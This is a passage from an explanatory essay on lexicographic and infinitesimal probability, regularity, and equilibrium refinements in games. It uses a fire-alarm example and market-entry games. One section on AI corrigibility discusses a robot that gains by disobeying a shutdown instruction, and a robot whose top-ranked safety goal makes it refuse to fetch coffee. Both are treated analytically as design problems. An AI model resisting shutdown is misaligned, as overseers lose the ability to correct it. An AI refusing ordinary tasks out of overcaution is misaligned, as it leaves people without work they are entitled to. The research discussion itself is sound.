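Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die that could conceivably land on an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the second distribution breaks the tie in favor of the second bet. If v is even slightly more than 1, the first bet is better. No value of v makes the agent indifferent. Landing on a corner is still a null event, but it stops being one if we add a third distribution that gives each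 of the eight corners 1/8.

We can rule out null events altogether by strengthening one more axiom. Savage required a better outcome to stay better in every state except null ones. If we remove the exception, every state must have positive probability in at least one distribution on the list, so the agent has conditional beliefs given every nonempty event. To condition on an event, we discard each distribution that gives it probability zero and apply the ratio formula to the others. Given the alarm, only p₂ is left, and it gives the same beliefs as the Popper function.

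Blume and colleagues prove that the shortened list represents the agent's conditional preferences in Savage's sense. The worker therefore ranks plans for the alarm the same way at nine as at ten, which a Popper function alone did not ensure. Roger Myerson's 1986 theory derives conditional beliefs from a separate preference relation for each event. Siniscalchi worries that nobody can observe one person's choices both after an alarm and after no alarm on the same morning. The lexicographic theory needs only choices made in advance.

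The second gain is admissibility, which means never choosing a dominated act (economists say "weakly dominated", since the two acts may be equally good in some states). Lexicographic agents avoid such acts because the better act's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. The two acts tie until the first distribution that gives positive probability to a state where the better act is strictly better, and under that distribution its expected utility is higher. In the alarm example, jumping from the window no longer ties with taking the stairs, because (0, −5) is worse than (0, −1).

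Giving every state an ordinary positive probability would be a simpler way to get both gains, but Blume and colleagues consider it too restrictive, chiefly because a player in a game may be certain what an opponent will do. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, describe the difficulty with two players, Ann and Bob. If Ann avoids dominated strategies, she should treat everything Bob could do as possible, but if she thinks he is rational, she should rule some of it out. With a lexicographic system, she can give Bob's rational strategies probability 1 in her first distribution and give his other strategies positive probability in later ones.

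### Distributions that overlap

The worker's two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no state has positive probability under both. Blume and colleagues call a list with this property a lexicographic conditional probability system. It corresponds to a continuity axiom of intermediate strength, which requires the states to fall into ranked groups, with continuity holding inside each group and each group infinitely more likely than the next. The whole list is then unique. These are the lists that Kemeny's method turns into Popper functions, so the two contain the same conditional beliefs. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, offers a natural way to think of such a list, as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. When the agent observes something that the current hypothesis gives probability zero, the agent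 drops that hypothesis and turns to the next.

If the distributions may overlap, a lower one can describe a very slight leaning between states that both have positive probability, which has nothing to do with surprise. In Halpern's example, two states are equally likely under the first distribution, while the second gives the first state probability 1. The agent would rather have a dollar in the first state than a dollar in the second, but would rather have $1.01 in the second than a dollar in the first. No conditional probability function on the two states yields these preferences.

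Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, think that a theory should allow hypotheses with overlapping supports. Someone may be confident that a coin is fair and hold, as a second hypothesis, that it favours heads. Both hypotheses give heads a positive probability, and nothing seems wrong with that. Dekel et al. also complain that the axiom behind disjoint supports does little more than restate that condition.

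Their other argument is that disjointness can disappear when we look at only part of a problem. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. Under the first hypothesis, each picks A or B at random. Under the second, one picks A and the other picks C, and each player is equally likely to be the one who picks A. No pair of choices is possible under both hypotheses, but if we look only at one player's choice, A has probability 1/2 under each. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023), a later study of reasoning in games, also omits the restriction.

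A coin example from Blume and colleagues shows a problem with overlapping supports. The first distribution gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and the second gives 1/2 each to heads and to the coin landing on its edge. A bet on heads is worth 2 if the coin lands heads, and another act is worth 1 on heads or tails. Both are worth 1 under the first distribution, but under the second they are worth 1 and 1/2, so the agent prefers the bet on heads. If the other act is also worth 2 when the coin lands on its edge, its value under the second distribution rises to 1.5 and the preference reverses. The edge can therefore overturn the agent's preference conditional on heads or tails, even though each of these is infinitely more likely than the edge, which cannot happen when the supports are disjoint.

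Splitting heads into two states, an honest toss that lands heads and a rigged toss that must land heads, could restore disjointness. Blume and colleagues accept this as a way to picture the beliefs but not as a replacement for the general theory. If nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so choices cannot reveal their separate probabilities.

The alarm example gives the same result either way, because its first distribution contains only *n* and, as shown earlier, mixing some of *n* into p₂ changes nothing.

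### When leaving costs something

The main objection to lexicographic probability is that the lower distributions matter only in exact ties. Suppose the utility of Leave on a quiet day is now −0.001, perhaps because the worker has to check the stairs each morning. Leave then scores (−0.001, −1), and Ignore still scores (0, −2.5). Ignore ranks higher because its first entry is higher, and it would do so even if being caught in a fire had a utility of −10 million.

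An agent who gave the alarm a small positive probability would behave differently. If an alarm has a one-in-four chance of being real, Leave has the higher expected utility once the probability of an alarm is above about 1 in 1,500. If being caught in a fire has a utility of −10 million, that threshold falls to about four in ten billion.

Siniscalchi's structural preferences have the same feature. His example is a carmaker in the early 2000s that is virtually certain neither battery nor fuel-cell cars will work. If a subsidy leaves the firm to pay any part of the initial research cost, it will not invest, however large the potential profit. If the subsidy covers the whole cost, the firm invests, because it has nothing to lose and the technology might work. A firm with lexicographic probabilities would make the same choices.

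Even if utilities can take any value on a fine scale, the lower distributions can matter in practice because some ties are systematic. Leave and Ignore tied in the original example because they yield the same outcome in every state that p₁ allows, so changing the utility of a quiet day changes both scores equally. The same is true of any two plans that differ only in what to do after an excluded event. Barelli and Galanis (2012), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, build a theory of games around such ties without using lexicographic beliefs. Their players have ordinary beliefs and a separate list of sets of opponents' strategies. They use the list only to choose between strategies that lead to the same outcome if those beliefs are right.

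The lower distributions also guide choices after a surprise, whether or not the options were tied before it. When the alarm sounds at ten, the worker discards p₁, so the loss of 0.001 on quiet days no longer counts. The worker will then head for the stairs, even if they didn't seem worth checking at nine.

Neither reply helps with precautions that cost something beforehand. The worker will still sell the key for a penny and won't pay a penny for a fire extinguisher. That is absurd for a real office, but the fault seems to be that p₁ gives the fire probability zero. Someone who would pay a penny to be ready for a fire gives it a positive probability, and ordinary expected utility already covers that case. Siniscalchi makes this part of his definition of an implausible event, requiring that the agent refuse any bet on the event that carries even a small loss if it does not occur.

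In many problems, a single distribution would rank the acts exactly as the lexicographic system does. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), which uses lexicographic beliefs to study how to design rules for people whose characteristics are uncertain, describes a way to combine the list into one distribution. With two levels, it is (1 − r)·p₁ + r·p₂ for some r between 0 and 1. For the worker this gives (1 − r, 3r/4, r/4). When there are only finitely many acts to compare, a small enough r gives the same ranking. No single r works if the possible losses in a fire have no limit, because a bad enough fire will outweigh the 0.001. An infinitesimal r would work even then.

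### Ranking goals instead of distributions

Lexicographic utility applies the same ordering to utility functions. The agent has one probability distribution and a ranked list of utility functions, and a lower-ranked function matters only when acts tie on all the higher ones. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if we drop continuity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries, utilities become lists of numbers compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem and adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that chance.

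Ranked goals and ranked distributions have opposite effects on how much remote dangers matter to a decision. If a worker ranks not being caught in a fire above everything else and thinks the chance of a fire is one in a trillion, the worker would give up a year's salary to keep the key. A worker who gives fire positive probability only in p₂ would not give up a penny for it. If the chance of a fire is exactly zero, ranking the goals does not break the tie between Leave and Ignore, because both plans carry no risk of fire and yield the same quiet day, so they tie on every goal.

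Recent work on AI uses ranked goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. It has five utility functions, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the assigned task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises an ordinary weighted sum,

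α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with the weights set far enough apart to protect the higher goals. One of the conditions is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where B is a limit on how good or bad the task's outcome can be. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1. In Nayebi's one-step model, that loss is always larger than anything the agent could gain on the task. Since the total is a single real number, these preferences satisfy continuity.

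Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why a fixed bonus may not be enough to make a robot obey a shutdown instruction. The bonus has to exceed whatever the robot could gain by disobeying, and that gain grows with the number of tasks it has left. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot could no longer choose between better and worse ways of doing its work. They therefore use a strict ranking, with compliance first and the tasks second.

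A strict ranking is impractical when the top goal is always slightly at risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They think shutdown is easier to rank first because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies strict priorities to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In one experiment, the agent is trained first to reduce crashes, then to reduce speeding, and only then to increase the reward.

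None of these rankings gives the agent a reason to plan for a shutdown it is certain will not happen. If a robot gives the shutdown instruction probability zero, a plan to obey it and a plan to evade it have the same expected score on every goal, even if obedience is its top goal. To prefer the obedient plan in advance, the robot would also need something like p₂, a further distribution in which the instruction arrives.

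## Infinitesimal probabilities, and whether anything possible should get zero

An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No real number is infinitesimal, but mathematicians can add infinitesimals to the real numbers and calculate with them much as before. Probabilities that may take infinitesimal values are called nonstandard probabilities. If the worker gives the alarm an infinitesimal probability instead of zero, the ratio formula works again and the plans for the alarm no longer tie. Some philosophers go further and hold that every genuine possibility should have a probability above zero, a condition called regularity.

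### The alarm with an infinitesimal chance

For the alarm, we only need to add one infinitesimal, ε, along with everything we can build from it and the real numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. To compare two such numbers, we look first at their real parts, then at the multiples of ε, then at the multiples of ε², and so on. So 3 + 5ε is greater than 3 + 2ε, but 3.001 is greater than both, and a million times ε is less than one millionth. Halpern calls the real number closest to a given number its "standard part". The standard part of 3 + 5ε is 3, and that of ε is 0.

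Mixing the worker's two distributions with weights 1 − ε and ε gives these probabilities:

| | *n* (no alarm) | *f* (false alarm) | *r* (real fire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − ε | 3ε/4 | ε/4 |
| Leave | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Leave has an expected utility of (3ε/4)·(−1) + (ε/4)·(−1) = −ε, and Ignore has an expected utility of (ε/4)·(−10) = −2.5ε. Leave is better by 1.5ε, so the worker keeps the key to the fire exit.

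When the alarm sounds, the worker divides as usual:

P(*r* given alarm) = (ε/4) / (3ε/4 + ε/4) = 1/4.

Leave is now worth −1 and Ignore −2.5. These are the earlier values divided by ε, so the ranking cannot change between nine o'clock and ten. The worker doesn't need a special rule for surprises or a second, backup distribution.

But the worker will still sell the key for a penny. If the penny is worth a positive real amount c, selling gives c − 2.5ε and keeping the key gives −ε. Selling is better because 1.5ε is smaller than any positive real c. In this respect, an infinitesimal chance of a fire is like a lower-ranked distribution and unlike a one-in-a-trillion chance. Only an infinitely bad fire would change the result. If being caught in one had a utility of −10/ε, Ignore would be worth −2.5, and the worker would pay a non-infinitesimal amount to keep the key.

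### How the formalisms relate

These similarities are no accident. Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, proved that four ways of describing beliefs about finitely many states are equivalent:

- conditional probabilities given every nonempty set of states, as in a Popper function with no abnormal states;
- ranked lists of distributions with disjoint supports;
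- logarithms of the likelihood ratios between states, with infinity allowed as a value;
- a restricted class of infinitesimal probabilities, which Hammond calls canonical.

In the worker's case, a false alarm is three times as likely as a real fire, so the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.1. A quiet day is infinitely more likely than either, so the logarithms of those ratios are infinite.

If we lift Hammond's restriction, infinitesimal probabilities match the wider class of ranked lists, whose distributions may overlap. To translate a list of three distributions, we form

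(1 − ε − ε²)·p₁ + ε·p₂ + ε²·p₃.

Halpern proves that when there are finitely many states, every list has an infinitesimal probability that ranks all acts the same way, and vice versa. It doesn't matter which infinitesimal we use. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel had a similar result, but it left open whether the infinitesimal probability might have to change with the agent's utility function. Halpern shows that the same one works for every utility function.

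With infinitely many states, ranked lists no longer always match infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose each natural number is equally likely to be drawn, and people bet on sets that either contain finitely many numbers or leave out finitely many. Infinitesimal probabilities can represent this by giving a set of k numbers probability kε and a set that leaves out k numbers 1 − kε. A Popper function can too, by giving each number an equal share within any finite set. But Halpern, using an example from Robert Stalnaker, shows that no ranked list can. The first distribution on the list to give some finite set a positive probability must give every number the same positive probability, to match the equal shares. That probability is more than 1/N for some N, so any N numbers together would have a probability above 1, which is impossible.

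The lottery violates countable additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of a sequence of non-overlapping events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. The Popper function gives each number probability zero, but someone is certain to draw one of them. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that countable additivity restores the match between Popper functions and ranked lists, provided that each distribution on the list gives probability zero to the sets on which later ones concentrate. The lists may then be infinitely long. Countable additivity does not restore the match between lists and infinitesimals, because although every list still has an infinitesimal counterpart, Halpern constructs countably additive infinitesimal probabilities that no list can reproduce.

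Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, connect Popper functions to a theory of infinitesimal probability developed by Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers. In this theory, an event's probability is roughly its share of a finite sample of states as the sample grows to include every state. Brickhill and Horsten prove that each probability function in the theory is infinitesimally close to a Popper function, and vice versa.

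To get a Popper function from infinitesimal probabilities, we take the standard part of every conditional probability. Going from a Popper function to infinitesimal probabilities is harder, because in this theory no single state can be infinitely more likely than another, and the worker's quiet day is infinitely more likely than an alarm. Brickhill and Horsten therefore replace each state with an infinite set of points. In the alarm example, each sample would contain k points for a false alarm, k for a real fire and more than k² for a quiet day. Each quiet point has weight 1, each false-alarm point 3/4 and each real-fire point 1/4. The alarm's share of the total weight is then less than 1/k, which falls below every positive real number as the samples grow. Real fires still make up exactly a quarter of the alarm's share in every sample.

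Brickhill and Horsten think this supports Popper's axioms, which do not obviously describe probability. Anyone who accepts shares of ever larger samples as a kind of probability has reason to accept Popper functions too.

### Differences that the translations hide

Vann McGee proved an earlier version of this result in 1994 and concluded that infinitesimals and Popper functions amount to the same thing. Halpern disagrees, because probabilities that are infinitesimally close can lead to different choices. In his earlier example, where one state is slightly more likely than the other, probabilities of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε yield the same Popper function as 1/2 each, but different preferences.

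Two assignments of infinitesimal probabilities can also differ in ways that make no difference to choice. Suppose an alarm in the worker's building and an alarm in a building across town each have probability ε of sounding. If the probability that both sound is ε², which is ε times ε, the alarms are independent. If it is ε³, they are dependent, because hearing one lowers the probability of the other from ε to ε². Yet Halpern shows that every pair of acts is ranked the same way under both assignments.

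Independence is nevertheless Hammond's main reason for wanting the full range of infinitesimals. With ordinary probabilities, we can find the joint distribution of two independent events by multiplying. The four equivalent descriptions don't allow this. If the worker has ruled out both a fire and a flood, a Popper function for each does not determine how likely a fire is given that one of the two has happened. If a fire instead has probability ε and a flood ε², the one that happened is almost certainly the fire. Halpern responds to the two alarms by defining a looser notion, approximate independence, which ignores infinitesimal differences. The alarms are approximately independent in both cases.

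### Arguments for regularity

Regularity would forbid the worker from giving probability zero to any possible outcome. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended the condition in 1955 under the name "strict coherence", and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended it in 1980. Some proposals for making AI systems accept shutdown depend on a version of it. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) sets out the main arguments for regularity and rejects them all.

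One argument against giving probability zero to anything possible concerns betting. An agent who gives a fire probability zero should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays its holder a dollar if there is a fire. But giving the ticket away could lose the agent a dollar and could not gain them anything, so it seems irrational for anyone who admits that a fire is possible.

Easwaran replies that a bet whose price exactly equals its expected value need not be fair. When the two are equal, the agent may decide on other grounds, such as the fact that one side of the bet can only lose. This reply doesn't undermine the familiar argument that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, because we can make each bet slightly better for the agent and still leave a guaranteed loss overall. The same adjustment defeats the argument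 for regularity, since an agent who gives a fire probability zero will happily sell the ticket for a penny, and that sale can leave the agent better off. Easwaran's agent needs a rule against dominated acts in addition to expected utility, and lexicographic probability already supplies such a rule.

Lewis's arguments concern learning. One starts from the fact that the ratio formula fails when the evidence has probability zero. As a result, according to *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, only one updating rule agrees with Bayes' rule if every possible world has positive probability, but otherwise many do. Lewis also complained that an agent who gives a hypothesis probability zero would "stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence.

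Popper functions answer the first complaint by supplying the missing conditional probabilities. They also partly answer the second. The worker's probability for a real fire can rise from zero to 1/4 when the alarm sounds, because the alarm had probability zero too. Evidence that had positive probability still can't raise a probability of zero.

But as Easwaran points out, infinitesimals have almost the same limitation. The probability of A given B is never more than P(A)/P(B). Suppose the worker gives a real fire probability ε/4 and then reads a report of faulty wiring. If the probability of getting that report was 1/10, the probability of a fire can rise to at most 2.5ε, which is still infinitesimal. If it is irrational for the worker's belief to change so little, the worker should start with an ordinary positive probability. Infinitesimals help only with evidence that was infinitesimally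 likely, and Popper functions already handle such evidence.

Perhaps the most intuitive argument is that zero should mean impossible. If a fire and a contradiction both have probability zero, the worker seems to be as confident that there will be no fire as that no contradiction will be true. Easwaran calls this reasoning the "numerical fallacy", because it assumes that a single number must represent the agent's whole attitude. We can instead compare the two propositions by supposing that at least one of them is true. On that supposition, a fire has probability 1 and a contradiction has probability 0, so a fire is more likely.

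### Enough numbers for every possibility

Regularity is harder to satisfy in larger spaces. Hájek's counting argument showed that uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities can't all have positive real probabilities. Easwaran gives the realistic example of a physical constant's exact value. Measurements narrow it down to a range, but for any number n, we can divide the range into n intervals that seem about equally likely. Each exact value lies in one of these intervals, so its probability is at most about 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, no positive real number is small enough, and a scientist must give each exact value a probability that is either zero or infinitesimal.

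Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, think that giving possible outcomes probability zero causes real problems. On the usual approach, a player in a fair lottery with one ticket for each natural number should be indifferent between owning a ticket and owning none, however large the prize, and cannot conditionalise on having won. If there is a ticket for every real number, the player should even be indifferent between owning no tickets and owning every rational-numbered ticket.

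Benci and colleagues start from four requirements. Every possible event must have a probability above zero, and every set of outcomes must have a probability. The probability of any collection of non-overlapping events must be the sum of their probabilities, however many there are. A set of outcomes of any size must be able to have a uniform distribution. Kolmogorov's standard axioms guarantee none of these. Benci and colleagues satisfy all four by using infinitesimals and by replacing the usual definition of an infinite sum with one based on growing finite samples.

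Hájek and Pruss also use a counting argument to show that no fixed set of numbers, even one that includes infinitesimals, can supply regular probabilities for every set of outcomes. Suppose we build up a large event by adding possible outcomes one at a time, continuing after infinitely many additions if necessary. Under regularity, each addition raises the event's probability, so each step requires a new number. There must therefore be at least as many numbers as outcomes, but for any set of numbers there is a larger set of outcomes. Benci and colleagues reply that we need not fix the numbers first. In their theory, the set of outcomes determines which numbers are available.

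That answers the objection for any given problem. It also means an agent who becomes aware of many new possibilities may need new numbers as well as new probabilities.

### Williamson's coin

In *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007), Timothy Williamson argues that no infinitesimal is small enough to be the probability of certain possible events. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let A be the event that it lands heads on every toss, and let A′ be the event that it lands heads on every toss after the first. One second after the first toss, someone else starts tossing a second fair coin. Let B be the event that this coin always lands heads.

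A and B are both endless runs of heads from a coin's first toss, and it shouldn't matter when the tossing starts. So P(A) = P(B). B and A′ are runs of heads at exactly the same times, so P(B) = P(A′). But A requires heads on the first toss as well as A′, and the tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½·P(A′). Putting these together,

P(A) = ½·P(A), and therefore P(A) = 0.

Infinitesimals obey the same laws of arithmetic, so they make no difference to this calculation.

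A defender of regularity has to reject one of the equalities. Benci and colleagues endorse what they call the Euclidean principle, that an event is less probable than any larger event that contains it. Since A′ is larger than A and contains it, A must be less probable than A′, and B cannot be as probable as both. Ruth Weintraub argued in 2008 that B is more probable than A. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, also disputes the premise that two events must be equally probable because they have the same structure, and holds that the argument had been refuted before Williamson published it.

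Parker (2021), in *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument*, identifies the central question as whether chances depend only on intrinsic, qualitative circumstances. If they do, starting the tosses a second later cannot change a coin's chance of landing heads forever. Denying this has drawbacks, because the problem extends beyond coins. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues that regular probabilities must sometimes change when we merely move or rotate a set of outcomes, even a simple one.

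A fair spinner shows how this can happen. We mark a starting point on the rim, then continue in one direction, marking a point every radian (about 57 degrees) without end. No two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. If we rotate all the marks by one radian in the same direction, each lands where the next one was, so the rotated set is the original without its starting point. Regularity makes the starting point's probability positive, so the rotated set must be less probable than the original. But the spinner is fair, so rotating the set should not change its probability.

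*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* concludes that physical laws that treat all places and times alike cannot determine regular chances. This seems a strong objection to regularity for physical chances. It is weaker for degrees of belief, since a person may have to give up some attractive principle in infinite cases anyway. Popper functions faced a similar conflict between symmetry and independence in Dorr's example of a coin with no first toss.

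Easwaran avoids the conflict by letting some events be incomparable in likelihood. A, A′ and B all have probability zero. A′ still counts as more likely than A because it contains A and more, but B can't be compared with either.

### Which infinitesimal?

The alarm example doesn't determine whether the alarm should have probability ε, 2ε or ε². With 2ε, Leave is worth −2ε and Ignore −5ε, and the worker makes the same choices as with ε. Hájek complained that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable", because nobody can pick out the one a given proposition is supposed to have.

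Easwaran develops this into an argument about the hyperreals, a much richer system of numbers that Abraham Robinson constructed in the 1960s and that Lewis and Skyrms recommended for probabilities. The argument has four premises. A complete physical description of the world determines how strongly each person believes each proposition. That description needs only real numbers. The rule that maps the physical facts to the beliefs is simple enough that the usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, settle whether it exists. Those axioms do not settle whether any rule that turns real numbers into hyperreal ones exists. Easwaran concludes that no physical agent has hyperreal degrees of belief in ordinary propositions.

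Someone could reject the premises about physics or the mind, though Easwaran thinks it would be odd to do so just to save regularity. The conclusion also applies only to Robinson's system. The numbers in the alarm example are ratios of polynomials in ε, which we can write down without the axiom of choice.

In *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, Pruss (2018) denies that the axiom of choice stops anyone from specifying a particular hyperreal system. But he finds the choice of values arbitrary, because we can replace the infinitesimals in a regular probability with others that fit the situation equally well.

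How much this arbitrariness matters depends on what the infinitesimals are for. The zero and unit of a utility scale are also arbitrary, but this is harmless because they do not affect any choice. Easwaran similarly accepts hyperreals as a convenient way to describe beliefs whose actual structure is simpler. Used in this way, ε stands for what ε, 2ε and ε² have in common, and the worker's beliefs about the alarm are the same as in the ranked list. The objection has more force against the claim that everyone who thinks a fire is possible must have some particular infinitesimal degree of belief in it.

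### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

People often treat possible outcomes as if they had probability zero, contrary to regularity. Someone who drives to the shop for a missing ingredient knows that a fatal crash is possible, but does not weigh it against the meal. Risk managers do this deliberately, setting a threshold and dismissing any risk below it as *de minimis*, or too small to matter.

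Ignoring risks below some threshold has some appeal because very small probabilities can dominate an expected-utility calculation. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill several billion people. If you give the threat a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, refusing leads to several deaths on average, so handing over the wallet maximizes expected utility. Lowering the probability doesn't help for long, because the stranger can always threaten something worse. A threshold also helps agents with strictly ranked goals. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else could then drive to fetch coffee, despite the tiny risk of killing someone on the way.

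A simple version of the rule discards every outcome with a probability below the threshold and then conditionalises on none of them occurring. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and a fire has a chance of one in 2,000, split equally among ten possible causes. We keep fire if we list it as a single outcome, but if we list the causes separately, each has a chance of one in 20,000 and we discard them all.

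Repeated risks raise a similar difficulty. A one-in-100,000 daily chance of a fatal accident is below the threshold, but over 7,500 working days the chance of at least one is about 7 per cent. In a lottery with a million tickets, the rule discards every possible winner and then requires us to conditionalise on nobody winning. If the lottery must have a winner, this is impossible, so the ratio formula gives 0/0.

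Discarding the chance of an alarm also brings back the worker's original problem. Even if the chance was really one in a trillion, Leave and Ignore now tie, and the worker has no belief about fires to act on when the alarm sounds. One remedy is to keep the discarded outcomes, with their relative probabilities, as a second distribution. The worker would then have a lexicographic system with a plan for the alarm, but would still refuse to spend even a penny preparing for it in advance.

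## Planning for events the agent is sure will not happen

If the office worker has no plan for the alarm, nobody suffers unless the alarm sounds. But in a game, where the outcome depends on several people's choices, one person's plan for an event that everyone has ruled out can determine what the others do, and so whether the event happens.

### A threat that nobody tests

Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent firm can share the market or start a ruinous price war. The payoffs come from a game in van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, which resembles one that Reinhard Selten published in 1965:

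| | Newcomer | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 1 | 3 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent shares | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the incumbent plans to fight and the newcomer knows it. The newcomer would get 0 by entering, so it stays out and gets 1. The incumbent is sure nobody will enter, so it expects 3 whether it plans to fight or to share. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan, so this pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would rather share and get 1 than fight and get 0. In another equilibrium, the incumbent plans to share and the newcomer enters.

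The incumbent's indifference is the same kind as the worker's indifference between Leave and Ignore. Hammond notes that a person deciding alone could delete every branch of probability zero and think about one only if it came up. The newcomer can't do this, because what it should do now depends on how the incumbent would react. This problem can arise even when the players have identical interests, as they do in Hammond's example. The first player can stop, which gives each of them 1, or pass the move to the second, who chooses between 2 each and 0 each. In one equilibrium the second player plans to choose 0, so the first stops and both get 1 instead of 2.

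Selten's first remedy, now known as subgame perfection, was to require an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. After entry, only the incumbent has a choice to make. It gets 1 if it shares and 0 if it doesn't, so subgame perfection requires it to share and rules out the empty threat.

It has less to offer when the player who moves doesn't know exactly what has happened. Adapting another of van Damme's examples, suppose the newcomer can enter with strong or weak finances, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the finances. Each cell gives the newcomer's payoff first:

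| | Incumbent shares | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter strong | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Enter weak | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

Let q be the probability that the newcomer is weak, given that it has entered. Fighting is worth 3q to the incumbent and sharing is worth 1, so the incumbent should fight if q is above one third. If the incumbent would fight, the newcomer stays out, so entry has probability zero and the ratio formula gives 0/0 for q. If the incumbent would share, a strong newcomer enters and gets 3. The outcome therefore depends on a belief about an off-path situation, one that never arises if everyone follows the expected plan.

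### Trembling hands

In his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature. He proposed treating full rationality as the limit of slightly imperfect rationality. At every decision, each player has a small chance of making a mistake, and any available action might be the mistaken one. Every situation then has positive probability, so the ratio formula always applies. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the chance of a mistake goes to zero.

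In the first game, suppose the newcomer intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. Planning to fight is worth 3(1 − ε) to the incumbent, and planning to share is worth 3(1 − ε) + ε. Planning to share is therefore better for any ε above zero, which rules out the empty threat to fight.

In the second game, let the newcomer enter strong by mistake with probability aε and weak with probability bε. Then

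q = bε / (aε + bε) = b / (a + b).

The ε cancels, so q has a value even in the limit, but the value depends on which mistakes are more common. If the two mistakes are equally likely, q is one half and the incumbent fights. If the newcomer is four times as likely to enter strong, q is one fifth and the incumbent shares. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it survives at least one pattern of mistakes, so the equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out is trembling-hand perfect.

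In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed a stricter test, which requires a worse mistake to be vanishingly rare compared with a less serious one. If the incumbent fights, the newcomer gets 0 from entering weak and 1 from entering strong. Weak entry is the worse mistake, so q goes to zero, the incumbent shares, and the newcomer enters after all. Myerson's assumption is reasonable if people take more care to avoid worse mistakes, but less so if their mistakes come from misunderstanding the game.

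Selten's perfect equilibrium and Myerson's proper equilibrium can also be characterised without assuming that players make mistakes. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) does this by giving each player a ranked list of probability distributions over what the others will do.

### Beliefs as part of the equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the beliefs explicit. Their equilibrium includes a plan for each player and, at every point where a player has to move, a probability distribution over what may have happened. Each decision must be optimal for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of the beliefs the ratio formula would give if every action had a small positive probability. In the second market game, the incumbent's plan to fight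 meets both requirements for any q of at least one third.

Sequential equilibrium requires plans to be optimal only in the limit, whereas Selten also requires them to be optimal before the limit is reached. If everyone moves at once, no situation is off-path, so every Nash equilibrium is sequential, even one that uses dominated acts, which Selten's test would exclude. But according to van Damme, the two concepts select the same equilibria for almost all payoffs.

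It is harder to say why beliefs should be limits of this kind. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player looks for a second hypothesis about how everyone has been playing and forms beliefs from that. They claimed that consistent beliefs can always be explained this way, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that some cannot. Van Damme thinks the mistake was to explain beliefs by second hypotheses. A player who now believes that the others were following a different plan should expect them to continue with it, but in a sequential equilibrium the player expects them to return to the original one.

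A recent alternative attributes the surprise to a slight difference in the game. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé 2025) studies equilibria that one can approximate by slightly changing the payoffs and adding a small chance that a player follows some fixed pattern of behaviour. For typical payoffs, these are the equilibria that pass Selten's test when it is applied to the players' complete plans.

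### What a surprise reveals

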